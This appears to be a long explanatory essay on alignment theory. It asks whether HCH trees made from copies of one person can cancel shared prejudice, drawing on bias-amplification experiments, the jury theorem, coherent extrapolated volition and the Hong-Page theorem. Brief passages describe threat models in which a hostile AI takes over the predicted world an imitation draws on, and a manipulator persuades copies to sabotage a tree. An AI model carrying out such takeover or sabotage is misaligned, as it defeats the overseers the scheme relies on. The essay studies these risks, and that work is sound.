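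The find-and-recognize argument therefore works for errors that come from not having thought of something. If Nora would trust the newcomer as soon as someone mentioned the accounts, one copy who mentions them can change the tree's answer. But if she would explain the accounts away, the answer will stay the same even when three hundred copies mention them.

### Patterns that reinforce themselves

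In the steps described so far, the template brings the same disposition to each question separately. Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, described how messages between copies could also strengthen a way of thinking. He borrowed the idea of an attractor from the mathematics of dynamical systems. In HCH, an attractor is a set of messages where a person who receives one sends out another from the same set. For example, a very sad question might lead each copy who reads it to write a very sad subquestion.

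An attractor also has to survive small changes. A flashing pattern that brainwashed people into copying it exactly would be a poor attractor, since a slight copying error would break it. Steiner expected the most durable attractors to look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human nature, which corrects deviations by itself. The examples he suggested were ways of framing a problem, emotional styles, arguments for working on something else, and conspiracy theories.

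As an invented example, suppose that when a copy of Nora passes on part of a neutral question about people, she makes it suspicious 20 percent of the time, for instance by turning "Who has the key?" into "Who could have copied the key?" When she passes on part of a suspicious question, it stays suspicious 95 percent of the time. If the question at the top is neutral, 20 percent of the questions one level down are suspicious. The share rises to 61 percent five levels down and 75 percent ten levels down, and it approaches 80 percent as the tree gets deeper.

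Answers travel in the opposite direction, and Steiner's claim about them is weaker. A copy who combines several answers also knows her own question, so a small set of answers is unlikely to determine what she writes. He therefore spoke of "probable attractors", which are likely, but not certain, to persist through many levels.

A commenter objected that human research goes through similar cycles, since people build on their own earlier thoughts, so anyone who expects HCH to get stuck should expect the same of researchers. Steiner agreed that the process is similar but pointed out some differences. HCH is a psychological "monoculture", so a pattern that suits the template meets nobody who would resist it. The copies can also tell each other far less than a person remembers from one day to the next, and they have to send back something that looks like an answer. He expected the monoculture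 to make attractors larger, stranger and longer-lasting. (The commenter suggested building the tree from several people instead.)

Steiner called this part of his account pure speculation and wondered whether anyone had data on how moods spread from person to person through a chain of messages.

### Judgments passed between people

A large experiment on a simpler kind of message found that passing judgments along can strengthen a bias. In *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, Hardy, Thompson and colleagues (2023) showed people 100 blue and green dots for one second and asked which color was more common. Everyone earned a bonus for a correct answer. Some participants also earned money for every dot of one color, whatever they answered, and this tended to make them see more dots of that color.

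The first experiment had 2,400 participants in 40 separate populations, each with eight successive groups of eight. In half of the populations, people judged alone, while in the others they saw how the previous group had judged the same dots.

| Condition | Chose the color that paid | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for a color, alone | 56.2% | 60.8% |
| Paid for a color, saw earlier judgments | 61.8% | 64.6% |
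| Not paid for a color, alone | 52.6% | 60.4% |
| Not paid for a color, saw earlier judgments | 51.2% | 65.4% |

(For people who were not paid for a color, the first figure refers to a color that the researchers assigned for comparison.)

Seeing other people's judgments made the paid participants both more biased and more accurate. The two results are compatible because the color that paid was correct half of the time. Based on the table, accuracy rose from 67 to 76 percent when that color was correct and fell from about 55 to 53 percent when it was not. Hardy and colleagues likewise found that the gain was concentrated on questions where the bias favored the correct answer. The pattern was less clear in the second experiment. Assuming the color that paid was again correct half of the time, accuracy rose by about 8 points on those questions and by 3 on the others.

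Hardy and colleagues explained the compounding with a simple model. If k of the n people in the previous group answered green, the next person's log-odds of answering green are:

α(k − n/2) + γ + β

Here α is the influence of each earlier answer, γ is the evidence from the dots, and β is the person's own bias. The earlier answers already reflect γ and β, and the new person adds both again.

Suppose the dots are evenly balanced and α and β are both 0.25. A person judging alone answers green 56.2 percent of the time. If each group of eight sees the previous group's average result, the share of green answers rises to 59.3 percent in the second group and 60.7 percent in the third, and levels off at 62 percent. In log-odds, the bias roughly doubles, even though the people in the last group are individually no more biased than those in the first.

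In the model, people take earlier answers at face value and don't allow for the bias in them. Copies of Nora would at least know that every report comes from someone exactly like themselves. A copy could reason that a colleague's distrust just repeats her own, and give it no extra weight. But she would first have to recognize it as distrust, and Nora considers it good sense about strangers.

Hardy and colleagues also tested a way to reduce the amplification. They estimated each participant's bias from all of that person's answers, and gave every answer a weight:

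weight = probability of the answer in the wider population / probability that this person would give it

An answer of "blue" got a high weight if it came from someone who strongly tended to see green. A computer then drew a new set of answers according to the weights and showed it to the next group. The method doesn't require anyone to know the correct answers.

The second experiment had 2,464 participants, and everyone in a given network earned money for the same color. People who judged alone chose that color 54 percent of the time, people who saw unaltered judgments 56.7 percent, and people who saw resampled ones 54.5 percent. Resampling therefore removed most of the amplification. Accuracy was 62.1 percent with resampling and 63 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In a third experiment, with 960 participants, answers from more biased people were more likely to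 reach the next group. Without resampling, participants chose the color that earned them money 57.6 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent with resampling.

Participants in these networks passed on a count of votes about the same dots, while copies in an HCH tree pass on explanations and usually work on different questions. An explanation could carry a bias further than a count does, or give the reader a chance to notice it. The bias in the experiments was also small and artificial, and participants had no prior opinions about green dots.

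Even when the researchers had given everyone in the networks the same incentive, some people were strongly biased and others hardly at all. The wider population also included people paid for the opposite color. Resampling depends on such differences. If 80 of Nora's copies refuse the newcomer a key and 20 agree, a designer could give the 20 more weight, but would need to know how people other than Nora would answer to decide how much. If all 100 refuse, resampling them can only produce a refusal.

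## Why a shared prejudice does not cancel out

Nora's distrust of the newcomer is a factual mistake, because the newcomer is honest. Other prejudices are about how much somebody matters. Suppose Nora also gives too little weight to the interests of foreigners and animals, and the village club has moles under its football pitch. Poison costs £40 and takes several days to kill them, while a trapper would remove them alive for £240. Someone asks the tree how much extra the club should be willing to pay to avoid poisoning the moles.

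Assume for now that the correct answer is £500. Nora's copies give answers between £10 and £50, with an average of £30, so the club buys the poison. The argument that more copies would not help has four premises:

1. Errors cancel only if some answers are too high and others too low.
2. Copies share the template human's dispositions.
3. A question that engages a prejudice moves every copy's answer in the same direction.
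4. Means, medians and majorities preserve a direction that all the answers share.

### Two biases that offset each other

Shared biases sometimes cancel. Suppose Nora values each mole's suffering at a tenth of the correct figure but believes there are ten times as many moles as there are. She then arrives at the correct total of £500, and so does every copy. But the errors cancel within each copy's answer, so a thousand copies are no more accurate than one.

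By the diversity prediction theorem, averaging the copies' answers reduces squared error even when every answer is too low, but the mean is still too low by the copies' average error.

### Copies in different moods

Copies with the same dispositions can still give different answers, since one of them may, for example, have just rescued a bird. Suppose five copies answer £0, £20, £60, £150 and £620, one too high and the others too low. Their mean is £170 and their median £60, and four of the five would refuse to pay the extra £200 for the trapper. Some of the error cancels, but adding more copies would only bring the mean closer to Nora's average.

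The copies could also talk to each other before answering. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deliberation helps because people exchange the sources of their judgments, such as information and ways of looking at a problem. A group whose members already reason alike therefore gains little from it. Copies of Nora start with the same upbringing and reading. One could later read about how moles feel pain while another reads about the poison, and sharing what they learn might correct a false belief. But none of them can contribute the outlook of someone who has always cared about animals.

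### Asking the question the other way round

A designer can make some shared biases favor each option equally. If Nora tends to say yes to whatever anyone proposes, half of her copies could consider a proposal to hire the trapper and the other half a proposal to buy the poison. The same method works if she tends to prefer whichever option comes first.

Varying the wording of a question doesn't cancel out her low regard for animals, because that depends on the question's subject. She says no to the trapper and yes to the poison. These answers are consistent, so a copy looking for contradictions finds nothing to correct. Subquestions that hide the moles might avoid the prejudice, but some copy eventually has to decide how much the moles matter.

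A more serious difficulty is that Nora may know about her prejudice and try to correct for it. Suppose she has read that people like her undervalue animals, so each copy multiplies its first figure by some amount. If the first figure is £30, a copy who multiplies by 3 answers £90, which is too low, and a copy who multiplies by 40 answers £1,200, which is too high. A large crowd of copies would average out these differences, and its mean would be right if the average multiplier were about 17. This exception depends on Nora knowing roughly how large her prejudice is. If she thinks doubling her first figure is generous, the crowd's mean will be near £60.

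### Other ways of combining answers

If every answer is below £500, the mean and the median are too, because both lie between the lowest and highest answers. Similarly, if each copy is more likely than not to vote against the trapper, a large enough crowd of copies that vary independently will almost certainly do the same.

Other rules can do better. The answers range from £10 to £50, so taking the highest gets slightly closer to the truth, and multiplying the mean by 17 gives £510. But whoever chooses such a rule has to know which way Nora errs. If she always wants to spend too much on the vet because she is sentimental about the club's old dog, taking the highest answer makes that error worse. Nobody can tell from Nora's answers alone which of these questions needs an upward correction.

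The four premises therefore give a sound argument about averaging and voting, provided that Nora doesn't recognize the prejudice well enough to correct for it. One copy could still find an argument that changes every copy's mind, as discussed in the previous section.

### What makes £30 the wrong answer

So far we have assumed that £500 is the correct answer. If the newcomer gets a key, the cash box will eventually show whether Nora was right, but nothing comparable will show how much the club should have spent on the moles. Her answer could be an error by any of at least three standards.

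One standard is a moral truth that does not depend on what anyone thinks. If the suffering of moles matters more than Nora believes, £30 is too low, even if no amount of reflection would persuade her. Her mistake is then easy to define but hard to detect, because people who disagree about the moles have no independent way to measure how much the moles' suffering matters.

Another standard is what Nora herself would conclude under better conditions. It can't be her present opinion, because then that opinion would always be correct. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) makes this objection to the view that something is wrong for a person whenever that person disapproves of it. On that view, nobody could make moral progress and there would be no point in reflecting. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes the better conditions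 as knowing all the facts, having considered all the arguments, and having perfect self-knowledge and self-control. Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with a man who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense he wants box B.

The last standard is what humanity in general would want after the same kind of reflection. The table compares the three standards, assuming that the moles' suffering matters morally whatever anyone thinks.

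| Situation | By moral truth | By Nora's own reflection | By humanity's reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora wrongly believes the poison is painless. She and most other people would care if they knew the facts. | Error | Error | Error |
| Nora would remain indifferent after any reflection, but most people would not. | Error | No error | Error |
| Nearly everyone, including Nora, would remain indifferent. | Error | No error | No error |

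The copies might answer £30 in all three situations. This could count as failing to correct a prejudice or as faithfully reporting Nora's values, depending on the standard used to judge their answers.

### When the tree sets its own standard

The jury theorem requires one of these standards, or something like them, to exist before the copies start work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that what makes a decision correct must not depend on who belongs to the group, how they deliberate or how they combine their votes. A standard that a society constructed for itself before the decision would be enough, so the theorem does not require moral truths that are independent of human beings. Nora's verdict after ideal reflection could therefore be the correct answer that her copies are trying to find, but the correct answer can't be defined as whatever the copies conclude.

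HCH lends itself to this second definition because it is Christiano's model of enlightened judgment. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano defines the value of a possible world as how good he would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. If that process is HCH, the tree's output defines Nora's values. By that standard, the tree is right if it answers £30, but £3 or £3,000 would have been equally right.

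If each tree's output defines the correct answer for that tree, it makes no sense to ask whether more copies make a tree more accurate. Suppose a tree of a thousand copies answers £30 and a tree of a million answers £300. Both answers are right. Someone could decide that only the larger tree's output counts, but they would need a reason other than accuracy.

Christiano does not seem to go this far, since he acknowledged problems with HCH as a model, and a model can have problems of this kind only if it is distinct from what it models.

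Letting the output define Nora's values is also unattractive because questions of value usually involve facts, and the copies can all get those facts wrong. If every copy believes the poison is painless and none of them checks, £30 becomes what Nora truly thinks the moles are worth. She might be horrified if she saw one dying, but by this definition her horror would be mistaken. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* objects to this same infallibility, which now belongs to the tree instead of to Nora's present opinion.

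Defining ideal reflection separately from the tree avoids this problem, but somebody then has to specify the process. Nora might settle on £500 if she starts by reading a naturalist's diary, and on £50 if she starts by visiting a farmer whose fields are full of molehills. She might approve of either route after taking it, so her approval doesn't show which was better. If most sensible ways of reflecting led her to somewhere between £300 and £700, her copies' answer of £30 would be an error whichever of them she chose. If they led anywhere from £10 to £1,000, her own reflection would provide no definite standard for judging whether the copies had made a mistake.

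### Many people, each of them changed

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a rival to HCH introduced earlier, has two steps that could each remove a prejudice. It works out what each person alive would want under better conditions, then combines those wishes.

Combining people's wishes offsets prejudice against foreigners better than prejudice against animals. Suppose the club has to choose between a new pavilion roof and aid for flood victims abroad. Nora favors her compatriots, but the flood victims and their neighbors favor theirs. When everyone's wishes count, these preferences at least partly offset each other. But no moles take part in the decision about the poison, and people in every country may undervalue moles.

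Arbital explains why the proposal leaves out other mammals. Giving animals a say could be a mistake, whereas if leaving them out is the mistake, the process can still correct it, as long as people would want that on reflection. Animals' extrapolated wishes might also be very strange, and including them could start a quarrel among the people who have to agree on the plan. The proposal therefore protects the moles only as far as extrapolated humans care about them.

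People who object to a shared prejudice might not need a majority, because the proposal weighs how strongly people hold their wishes. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity could counter a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. Arbital applies this to animals. Most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent AI, so a small group that strongly objected could prevail. If 95 people each favor poisoning moles with a strength of 1 and five each oppose it with a strength of 20, the opponents win by 100 to 95. If only two people oppose it that strongly and the other 98 mildly favor it, the opponents lose by 98 to 40.

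A minority may also lose if the majority benefits greatly from doing harm. Yudkowsky called it "a real possibility" that only 20 percent of people would turn out to care about fairness, and that the others would vote for a rule allowing anyone with enough computing power to create conscious beings and torture them. Arbital later proposed a safeguard in which the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors would decide whether to accept the result. If they rejected it, the process would run again without the parts of people's wishes that would disregard others if they had unchecked power. If they rejected that result too, the AI would shut down. This might stop a cruelty that the contributors would recognize, but contributors who shared everyone else's indifference to moles would approve the first result.

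Only the change that extrapolation makes in each person can help against a prejudice that nearly everyone holds. Yudkowsky wanted the process to discover which ordinary practices people would one day see as they now see slavery, and he suggested caging chimpanzees as one candidate. Extrapolation could reveal such a practice if people accept it because they lack information, have not heard a good argument or misunderstand their own motives. In an example from Arbital, someone believes that kindness makes them want to ban green shoes, until a printout of their emotions shows bitterness toward the people who wear them. But if people would still be indifferent to moles after learning all the facts, hearing all the arguments and fully understanding themselves, coherent extrapolated volition would preserve that indifference. It would then be an error only by the standard of a moral truth independent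 of human wishes.

When asked what should happen if someone disagreed with the result of the extrapolation, Yudkowsky allowed that it might be wrong and denied that it would have any moral authority. But he also asked how the process could determine what is wiser except from people's own judgment of wisdom.

HCH can make some of the same changes. Its copies can look up facts about moles and search for arguments, and one copy might ask another why she cares so little about animals. But every copy starts as the same Nora, with the same self-control and the same view of her own motives, and nothing in the procedure shows her a printout of her emotions. In theory, coherent extrapolated volition therefore corrects more than HCH does. This is partly because it describes a goal without explaining how to compute what a wiser Nora would want. HCH specifies a procedure, so its weaknesses are easier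 to see.

### Philosophical luck

Steiner, whose account of attractors appeared in the previous section, thought that HCH could never eliminate the template human's errors because that person has too much influence over it. If a question requires philosophical progress and the template is stuck in an unproductive way of thinking, every copy starts out stuck. The copy at the top also interprets the answers she receives to fit what she already believes. In the version Steiner considered, each copy has about two weeks, and judging by history, most people make little philosophical progress in that time.

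A template who knew this could ask her copies to search widely for anything that might change her mind. But Steiner expected such a search to turn up attractors, which spread whether or not they are true. Nora keeps her view of animals if she searches too narrowly, and may change it for a bad reason if she searches very widely. Steiner concluded that HCH is highly subject to "philosophical luck" on subjective matters.

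The commenter who expected researchers to get stuck wherever HCH gets stuck also argued that if people could plausibly find a way to align AI, a sufficiently reliable and amplified imitation of them would find it too. The commenter did not think the copies' short working lives made a decisive difference, because a copy could spend one week studying the previous copy's notes and another improving on them. This is slower than remembering the work, but progress can still accumulate.

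Steiner's claim about starting points is convincing because it follows from what the copies have in common. It applies most strongly to questions like the one about the moles. In mathematics, a copy with an unpromising approach can still recognize a correct proof, but when Nora judges an argument about animals, she relies on the same sense of what matters that may be at fault. The claim about attractors is more speculative, as Steiner acknowledged. Luck can also be good, since a template who already cared about animals would pass that concern on to every copy. Whoever chooses the template can improve the odds, but only by relying on their own opinion of who is wise.

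The commenter is right that HCH is not unusual in depending on luck. If Nora spent ten thousand years thinking about animals by herself, her starting point would influence the outcome too. But the reply compares an imitation with the research of the people it imitates, and real research involves many people who start from different places. A tree of copies of Nora imitates only her. If one of her colleagues would have objected to the poison, the tree can fail where their joint research would have succeeded. The commenter accepted that an imitation could include several people, which would make the comparison fairer.

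The reply is strongest if all the researchers share Nora's prejudice, but even then it shows only that the tree is no worse than they are. Research still has an advantage if it continues long enough for new people to join. In a thought experiment on Arbital, the ancient Greeks instruct a superintelligence to aim for glorious deaths in battle. Later generations could question that ideal because they grew up in different societies. A tree of copies of one ancient Greek could spend just as many years on the question, but every copy would have grown up in the same society.

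## Whether replacing copies with distinct people would help

The commenter who answered Steiner suggested running HCH with several people, such as the community of researchers who work on existential risk from AI. An AI system could learn to imitate the whole community, including its conversations, so that each node is a copy of the group. Or the members could communicate only in some fixed format, such as posts on a forum.

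But the commenter would not include the whole world, because a hostile AI would probably leak into the system. An imitation predicts what people would write, and the more of the world it has to predict, the more likely it is that a hostile AI has taken control in the predicted world and is writing the answers. Even a small group carries some of this risk, which the commenter thought was proportional to the rate of such takeovers times the amount of amplification. If the chance were one in 10,000 per simulated year, a tree with a thousand simulated years of work would have nearly a 10 percent chance of including a takeover.

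Replacing copies of one person with distinct people, or with copies of several people, can cancel only errors that some of those people don't make. If every node is a copy of a research community, every node contains the assumptions that all the community's members share. People often join a community because they already share its assumptions.

### How much error several people remove

Van Dolder and van den Assem's model of casino guesses extends easily to m people with n copies each, who all estimate the same number and average their answers:

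expected squared error = μ² + τ²/m + σ²/(mn)

As before, μ is the shared bias, τ² is the variance of personal bias and σ² is the variance of one person's answers. Adding copies reduces only the σ² term, while adding distinct people also reduces the τ² term. The next table uses invented values of 10 for μ, 400 for τ² and 100 for σ².

| Number of people | One copy each | Ten copies each | Unlimited copies each |
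|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 510 | 500 |
| 2 | 350 | 305 | 300 |
| 10 | 150 | 141 | 140 |
| 100 | 105 | 104.1 | 104 |
| Very many | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With these values, one copy each of two people gives a lower error than unlimited copies of one person. If the tree can hold only a fixed number of nodes, the last term is the same however the designer fills them, so it is best to use a different person for every node. However, adding more people can't bring the error below 100.

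The figure of 500 for a single template is an average over people whose biases vary widely. If personal biases follow a bell curve, about 40 percent of people, each copied without limit, would do better than the 140 expected from ten different people. Others would do far worse, so a designer who can't tell them apart is better off using ten people. Davis-Stober and colleagues likewise found that a weighted average of a crowd's judgments is almost always preferable to the judgment of its best member, even if the members are biased, unless someone can identify the best member with certainty.

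How much error people have in common depends on where they come from. Suppose 80 of the 100 units of common error come from beliefs that differ from village to village, and 20 from beliefs that people hold everywhere. Ten people from ten different villages, with unlimited copies each, would then have an expected squared error of 20 + 480/10 = 68, compared with 140 for ten people from one village. This is a reason to recruit widely, though the commenter's worry about hostile AI is a reason to limit how widely.

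### Where the people go in the tree

Most nodes in a tree work on different subquestions, so their errors do not simply average out. It also matters where each person goes.

Suppose 10 percent of people hold a certain prejudice, and 20 nodes work on subquestions where it matters. A designer could use copies of one person at every node, put a random person at each node, or have five new people vote at each node. The designer could also build five whole trees, each from copies of a different person, and take the majority of their final answers. The table shows how often the final answer is wrong under each design, depending on how many prejudiced nodes it takes to make an answer wrong.

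| Arrangement | One node spoils the answer | Two nodes | Four nodes | Five nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A random person at each node | 88% | 61% | 13% | 4% |
| Five new people vote at each node | 16% | 1.3% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| Five whole trees vote | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

With one template, the prejudice affects either all 20 nodes or none. With a random person at each node, it still affects two nodes on average, but most trees have at least one affected node. If one is enough to spoil the answer, the failure rate is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. Five random people include a prejudiced majority only 0.9 percent of the time. But a tree that votes at each node with a new group has 20 chances to draw such a majority, while a vote among five whole trees has only one. Using the same five people at every node would also give 0.9 percent,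 because all 20 votes would go wrong together or not at all.

Random people at each node do badly if one bad node can spoil the answer, as when each node checks one step of a long proof. They do much better if the final answer weighs 20 separate considerations and can still be right when a few of them are bad. If it took more than half of the nodes to spoil the answer, they would fail in fewer than one in a million trees.

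The 10 percent figure for a single template applies only before anyone knows who the template is. Nora certainly distrusts strangers, so a tree of her copies would misjudge the newcomer every time, and any of the other arrangements would do better.

If most people hold the prejudice, voting makes failure more likely. When 60 percent hold it, one random template fails 60 percent of the time, a vote of five whole trees fails 68 percent of the time, and a vote of 101 trees fails about 98 percent of the time.

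Separate trees also have a drawback, because a good idea in one tree cannot reach the others. Suppose 20 percent of people would think of checking the accounts the newcomer kept for another club, and everyone would accept the result. One template succeeds 20 percent of the time. Five separate trees that vote succeed only 6 percent of the time, because at least three of the five people have to think of the accounts. Five people who pass arguments to each other within one tree succeed 67 percent of the time, because only one of them has to think of the accounts.

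A designer could try to get both benefits by having the trees work separately, exchange arguments and then vote. But people can pass on biases along with ideas, as they did in Hardy and colleagues' experiments with colored dots, so the votes would no longer be independent.

### Less competent people

In the earlier example, a very large crowd of Nora's copies was right on 70 percent of yes-or-no questions, so it counts as one voter with a competence of 0.7. If two other people's crowds are just as competent, and the questions that mislead each person are unrelated, the majority of the three crowds is right 78.4 percent of the time. With nine such people, the figure is 90 percent. If the same questions mislead everyone, the figure stays at 70 percent.

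The newcomers can be less accurate than Nora and still help. If both are right on 65 percent of questions, the majority of three is right 74.1 percent of the time, which is better than Nora alone. If both are right on 60 percent, the majority is right 69.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than Nora. The accuracy they need rises with hers. If she were right on 95 percent of questions, they would each have to be right on more than 81 percent for the majority to improve on her.

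According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the competence of new members falls toward one half fast enough, the majority can become less reliable as the group grows, and can even approach the reliability of a coin toss. If everyone's competence stays above some fixed level higher than one half, the majority vote of independent members still approaches certain accuracy as the group grows, but adding some members can make the group less reliable.

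For estimates, the direction of the new person's error also matters. Suppose the average of Nora's copies is 20 visitors too low, a squared error of 400, and the designer averages it with an estimate from someone who is off by 30. If that estimate is also too low, the mean is 25 too low and its squared error rises to 625. If it is too high, the mean is 5 too high and the squared error falls to 25. If both directions are equally likely, the expected squared error is 325, so adding a less accurate person still helps on average, unless that person is off by more than about 35.

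Davis-Stober and colleagues concluded that the best judge to add to a crowd is one whose judgments differ as much as possible from the others'. Independent errors help, but errors in the opposite direction from the others' help more. They compare adding such a judge to hedging a portfolio with an asset that does well when the others do badly.

### The Hong-Page theorem

In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page published the best-known argument for diverse groups of problem solvers. Their theorem gives conditions under which a random group does better than a group of the individually best solvers. The theorem is directly relevant to HCH because its group of best solvers consists of copies of one solver.

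Each solver receives a proposed solution and either improves it or passes it on unchanged. The group stops when nobody can improve it. Romaniega gives a small example with four possible solutions, a to d. It is shown here with names added for the three solvers.

| Current solution | Quality | Nora changes it to | Omar changes it to | Pia changes it to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 25% | b | No change | b |
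| b | 50% | No change | c | No change |
| c | 75% | d | No change | No change |
| d | 100% | No change | No change | No change |

If each starting point is equally likely, Nora's final solution averages 75 percent quality, while Omar's and Pia's each average 69 percent. A hundred copies of Nora also average 75 percent, because they all get stuck at b. Nora and Omar together always reach d, since Omar gets her past b and she gets him past a and c. Omar and Pia without Nora average 81 percent, better than any number of copies of Nora, the best solver. But adding Pia to Nora doesn't help, because Nora can already make the only improvement Pia knows.

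The proof of the theorem works in the same way. Hong and Page assume that one kind of solver is better than all the others and that the pool contains an unlimited number of copies of each kind. In a large enough pool, the top scorers are then all copies of the best solver and get stuck in the same places. A large random group almost certainly includes every kind of solver, and Hong and Page also assume that for every solution except the best, at least one kind of solver can improve it. In Romaniega's example, ten solvers drawn at random, with each kind equally likely, include both Nora and Omar about 97 percent of the time.

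The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized the theorem in 2014, noting, among other things, that it can fail if two solutions are equally good, which the original article had not ruled out. Several defenders replied, mainly about Hong and Page's computer simulations. Romaniega argues that the assumptions practically guarantee the conclusion, because they make the random group unanimously reach the best solution every time. Romaniega also proves a similar theorem, without copies and with assumptions meant to be more realistic, in which ability outweighs diversity. On this view, the original theorem requires only someone who can make progress where the others are stuck, as Omar can but Pia can't, rather than diversity as such.

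The objection about copies is strong against people who use the theorem to defend democracy, as the political theorist Hélène Landemore does, because no country has to choose between random citizens and clones of its best one. It is much weaker here, since HCH does consist of clones. The theorem also assumes that all the solvers judge solutions by the same correct standard and that none ever makes a solution worse. These two assumptions are more doubtful in a tree. A group that satisfies them has no prejudice to overcome. If Nora thinks that refusing the newcomer a key is the better solution, she will undo Omar's improvement when it reaches her.

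The theorem therefore gives some support to replacing some copies with distinct people when the copies are stuck on a problem whose solution they would recognize, but none when they would reject the right solution.

### People who become more alike

A mixed group might not stay mixed if its members learn from one another. Hong, Page and Riolo (2012), in *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy*, simulated individuals who predict whether an outcome will be good or bad by looking at a few of the attributes that determine it. The group's prediction is decided by majority vote. In some versions, individuals learn only by trying out different attributes, while in others they can also copy the whole predictive method of someone who has earned more.

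Copying made the groups less accurate. The simulation also compared two kinds of reward. One paid a fixed amount for each correct prediction. The other split a fixed sum among everyone who was right, so a correct prediction earned more when most others were wrong. The most accurate groups were those whose members learned alone and split a fixed sum when they were right, although those members were individually the least accurate. These results come from simulated individuals, but a small invented example shows why they are plausible.

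Suppose five independent and equally important facts each count for or against the newcomer, and the right verdict is whichever side has more facts. Someone who looks at only one fact is right 69 percent of the time. If five people each look at a different fact and vote, the majority is always right. If four of them copy the fifth instead, the majority is right only 69 percent of the time, although each person is as accurate as before.

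The advantage disappears if one fact matters much more than the rest. Suppose the first fact decides the verdict unless the other four all oppose it. Someone who looks only at that fact is right 94 percent of the time, while five people who each look at a different fact and vote are right 75 percent of the time. Copies of a person who knows to look at the first fact would then do better than a diverse group with equal votes.

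### Different values and different words

One participant in a discussion of whether HCH would have the same problems as human institutions pointed out two differences between them. Real people all have different interests and values, even if most are consciously trying to help, and they are expensive, so institutions have to economize on them. Mixing distinct people into HCH would bring back the conflicts of interest.

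Suppose five people each say how much extra the club should pay to avoid poisoning the moles. Four say £30 and the fifth says £500, so the mean is £124. If the fifth person wants the club to pay £500, they could raise the mean to that amount by reporting £2,380 instead. Using the median would prevent this, but the answer would then be £30 even if the fifth person were right. Copies of Nora have no reason to exaggerate, because they all want the same thing.

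The five may also be answering different questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that voters in a presidential election might be choosing the candidate who would best promote the public good or the one who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. One member might estimate what the moles' suffering is worth, and another what the club's members would agree to pay. Each could be right, but the average of their answers would not estimate anything.

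Even people with the same values can misunderstand one another. Nora might ask whether a newcomer is reliable, meaning with money, and Omar might answer that the newcomer is always on time. A copy of Nora would know what she meant. If people misunderstand 2 percent of messages and copies misunderstand only 0.2 percent, the chance of at least one misunderstanding in 20 messages is 33 percent with distinct people and 4 percent with copies. Making each tree entirely from copies of one person avoids most of this problem.

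In trials with human workers, some misunderstanding is unavoidable even within a single node. Workers take time to answer subquestions, and a person who waits at a node for the answers gets extra time to think. Ought therefore considered having several workers play one node in turn, with the first handling everything up to the first subquestion and the next taking over from there. The second worker has to understand what the first was trying to do, which a real copy would remember.

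Distinct people can also give a manipulator more opportunities. An argument for sabotage that would persuade 1 percent of people has an 18 percent chance of persuading at least one of 20 random people, which is enough to sabotage a fragile tree. But a manipulator who has studied Nora can win over a tree of her copies with one argument that works on her. If five trees each used copies of a different person, the manipulator would have to persuade three of those people to change the majority verdict. As with prejudice, the effect of mixing depends on whether the tree requires every person to be sound or only most of them.

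### Who chooses the people

The 0.9 percent failure rate for five whole trees assumed that the five people were a random sample from a population in which 10 percent hold the prejudice. Suppose instead that the club's committee picks five people it trusts, and that 60 percent of the people it trusts hold the prejudice. The five trees would then fail 68 percent of the time, and their agreement might look like independent confirmation.

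Choosing people by competence has a similar weakness, because the designer needs a way to measure it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people without a university education might be just as competent as those with one, so excluding them could make the group worse. Past accuracy is a better guide for questions like attendance at the fête, where the answer soon becomes known. For the question about the moles, nobody has a record of correct answers, so the verdict depends largely on who chooses the judges.

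A lottery would avoid this problem. It would also remove one reason to think that a larger group might do worse. If a designer adds people in order from best to worst, each addition is weaker than the last, whereas the members of a larger group drawn afresh at random are no less competent on average. But a lottery among the villagers can only reproduce the village's common beliefs, and somebody still has to decide who may enter it.

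The people affected by an answer may also reasonably object that they had no part in it. The philosopher David Estlund grants that some people are more competent than others, but rejects rule by the most competent, because nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt and those excluded could rightly object. Estlund is writing about political decisions, and a tree that only estimates attendance doesn't rule over anyone. But the objection applies if the club must follow the tree's answer, and it applies to a single template at least as strongly as to a group of five.

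Another view is that fairness requires giving people a say even if they are provably less competent. On this view, mixing can be right even where it makes the answer less accurate. A designer who wants a fair decision about the villagers' money might include a person whose estimates make the mean worse.

### Imagining other people

Since mixing is difficult, Nora's copies could try imagining what other people would say instead. The experiments on second guesses suggested that this can bring out things a person already knows, but that it usually helps less than asking somebody else.

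Suppose Nora expects 80 people at the fête, her neighbor expects 120, and 100 will come. Averaging the two estimates gives the right answer. If Nora imagines her neighbor's estimate instead, she may think the neighbor is an optimist and guess 90, which brings the average only to 85. This still reduces the squared error from 400 to 225. But the neighbor expects 120 because a coach party has booked, which Nora hasn't heard about.

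Nora could talk to other people before anyone copies her. A year of conversations with newcomers, farmers and animal lovers might give every copy something that a tree of copies made before that year could never find. But the copies would still share her judgment, so if she decided that the animal lovers were sentimental, every copy would think so too.

The copies could also consult real people only when they need to. The commenter who suggested a community of researchers proposed a similar rule, that an AI imitating people should ask a real person whenever the evidence supports several incompatible predictions of what that person would say. Under this rule, Nora's copies would imagine the neighbor's answer unless they felt unsure of it, in which case they would ask. But Nora may feel surest about the people she understands least, so the copies might not doubt their guess about the neighbor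 and might never discover the coach party.

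## What panels of different AI models show about shared errors

If anyone builds a working version of the tree, AI models will probably answer the subquestions, as they do in iterated amplification, so evidence about mixing models applies directly to the trees people might build. This evidence is plentiful because hundreds of models have answered the same thousands of questions, which would be very expensive to arrange with people.

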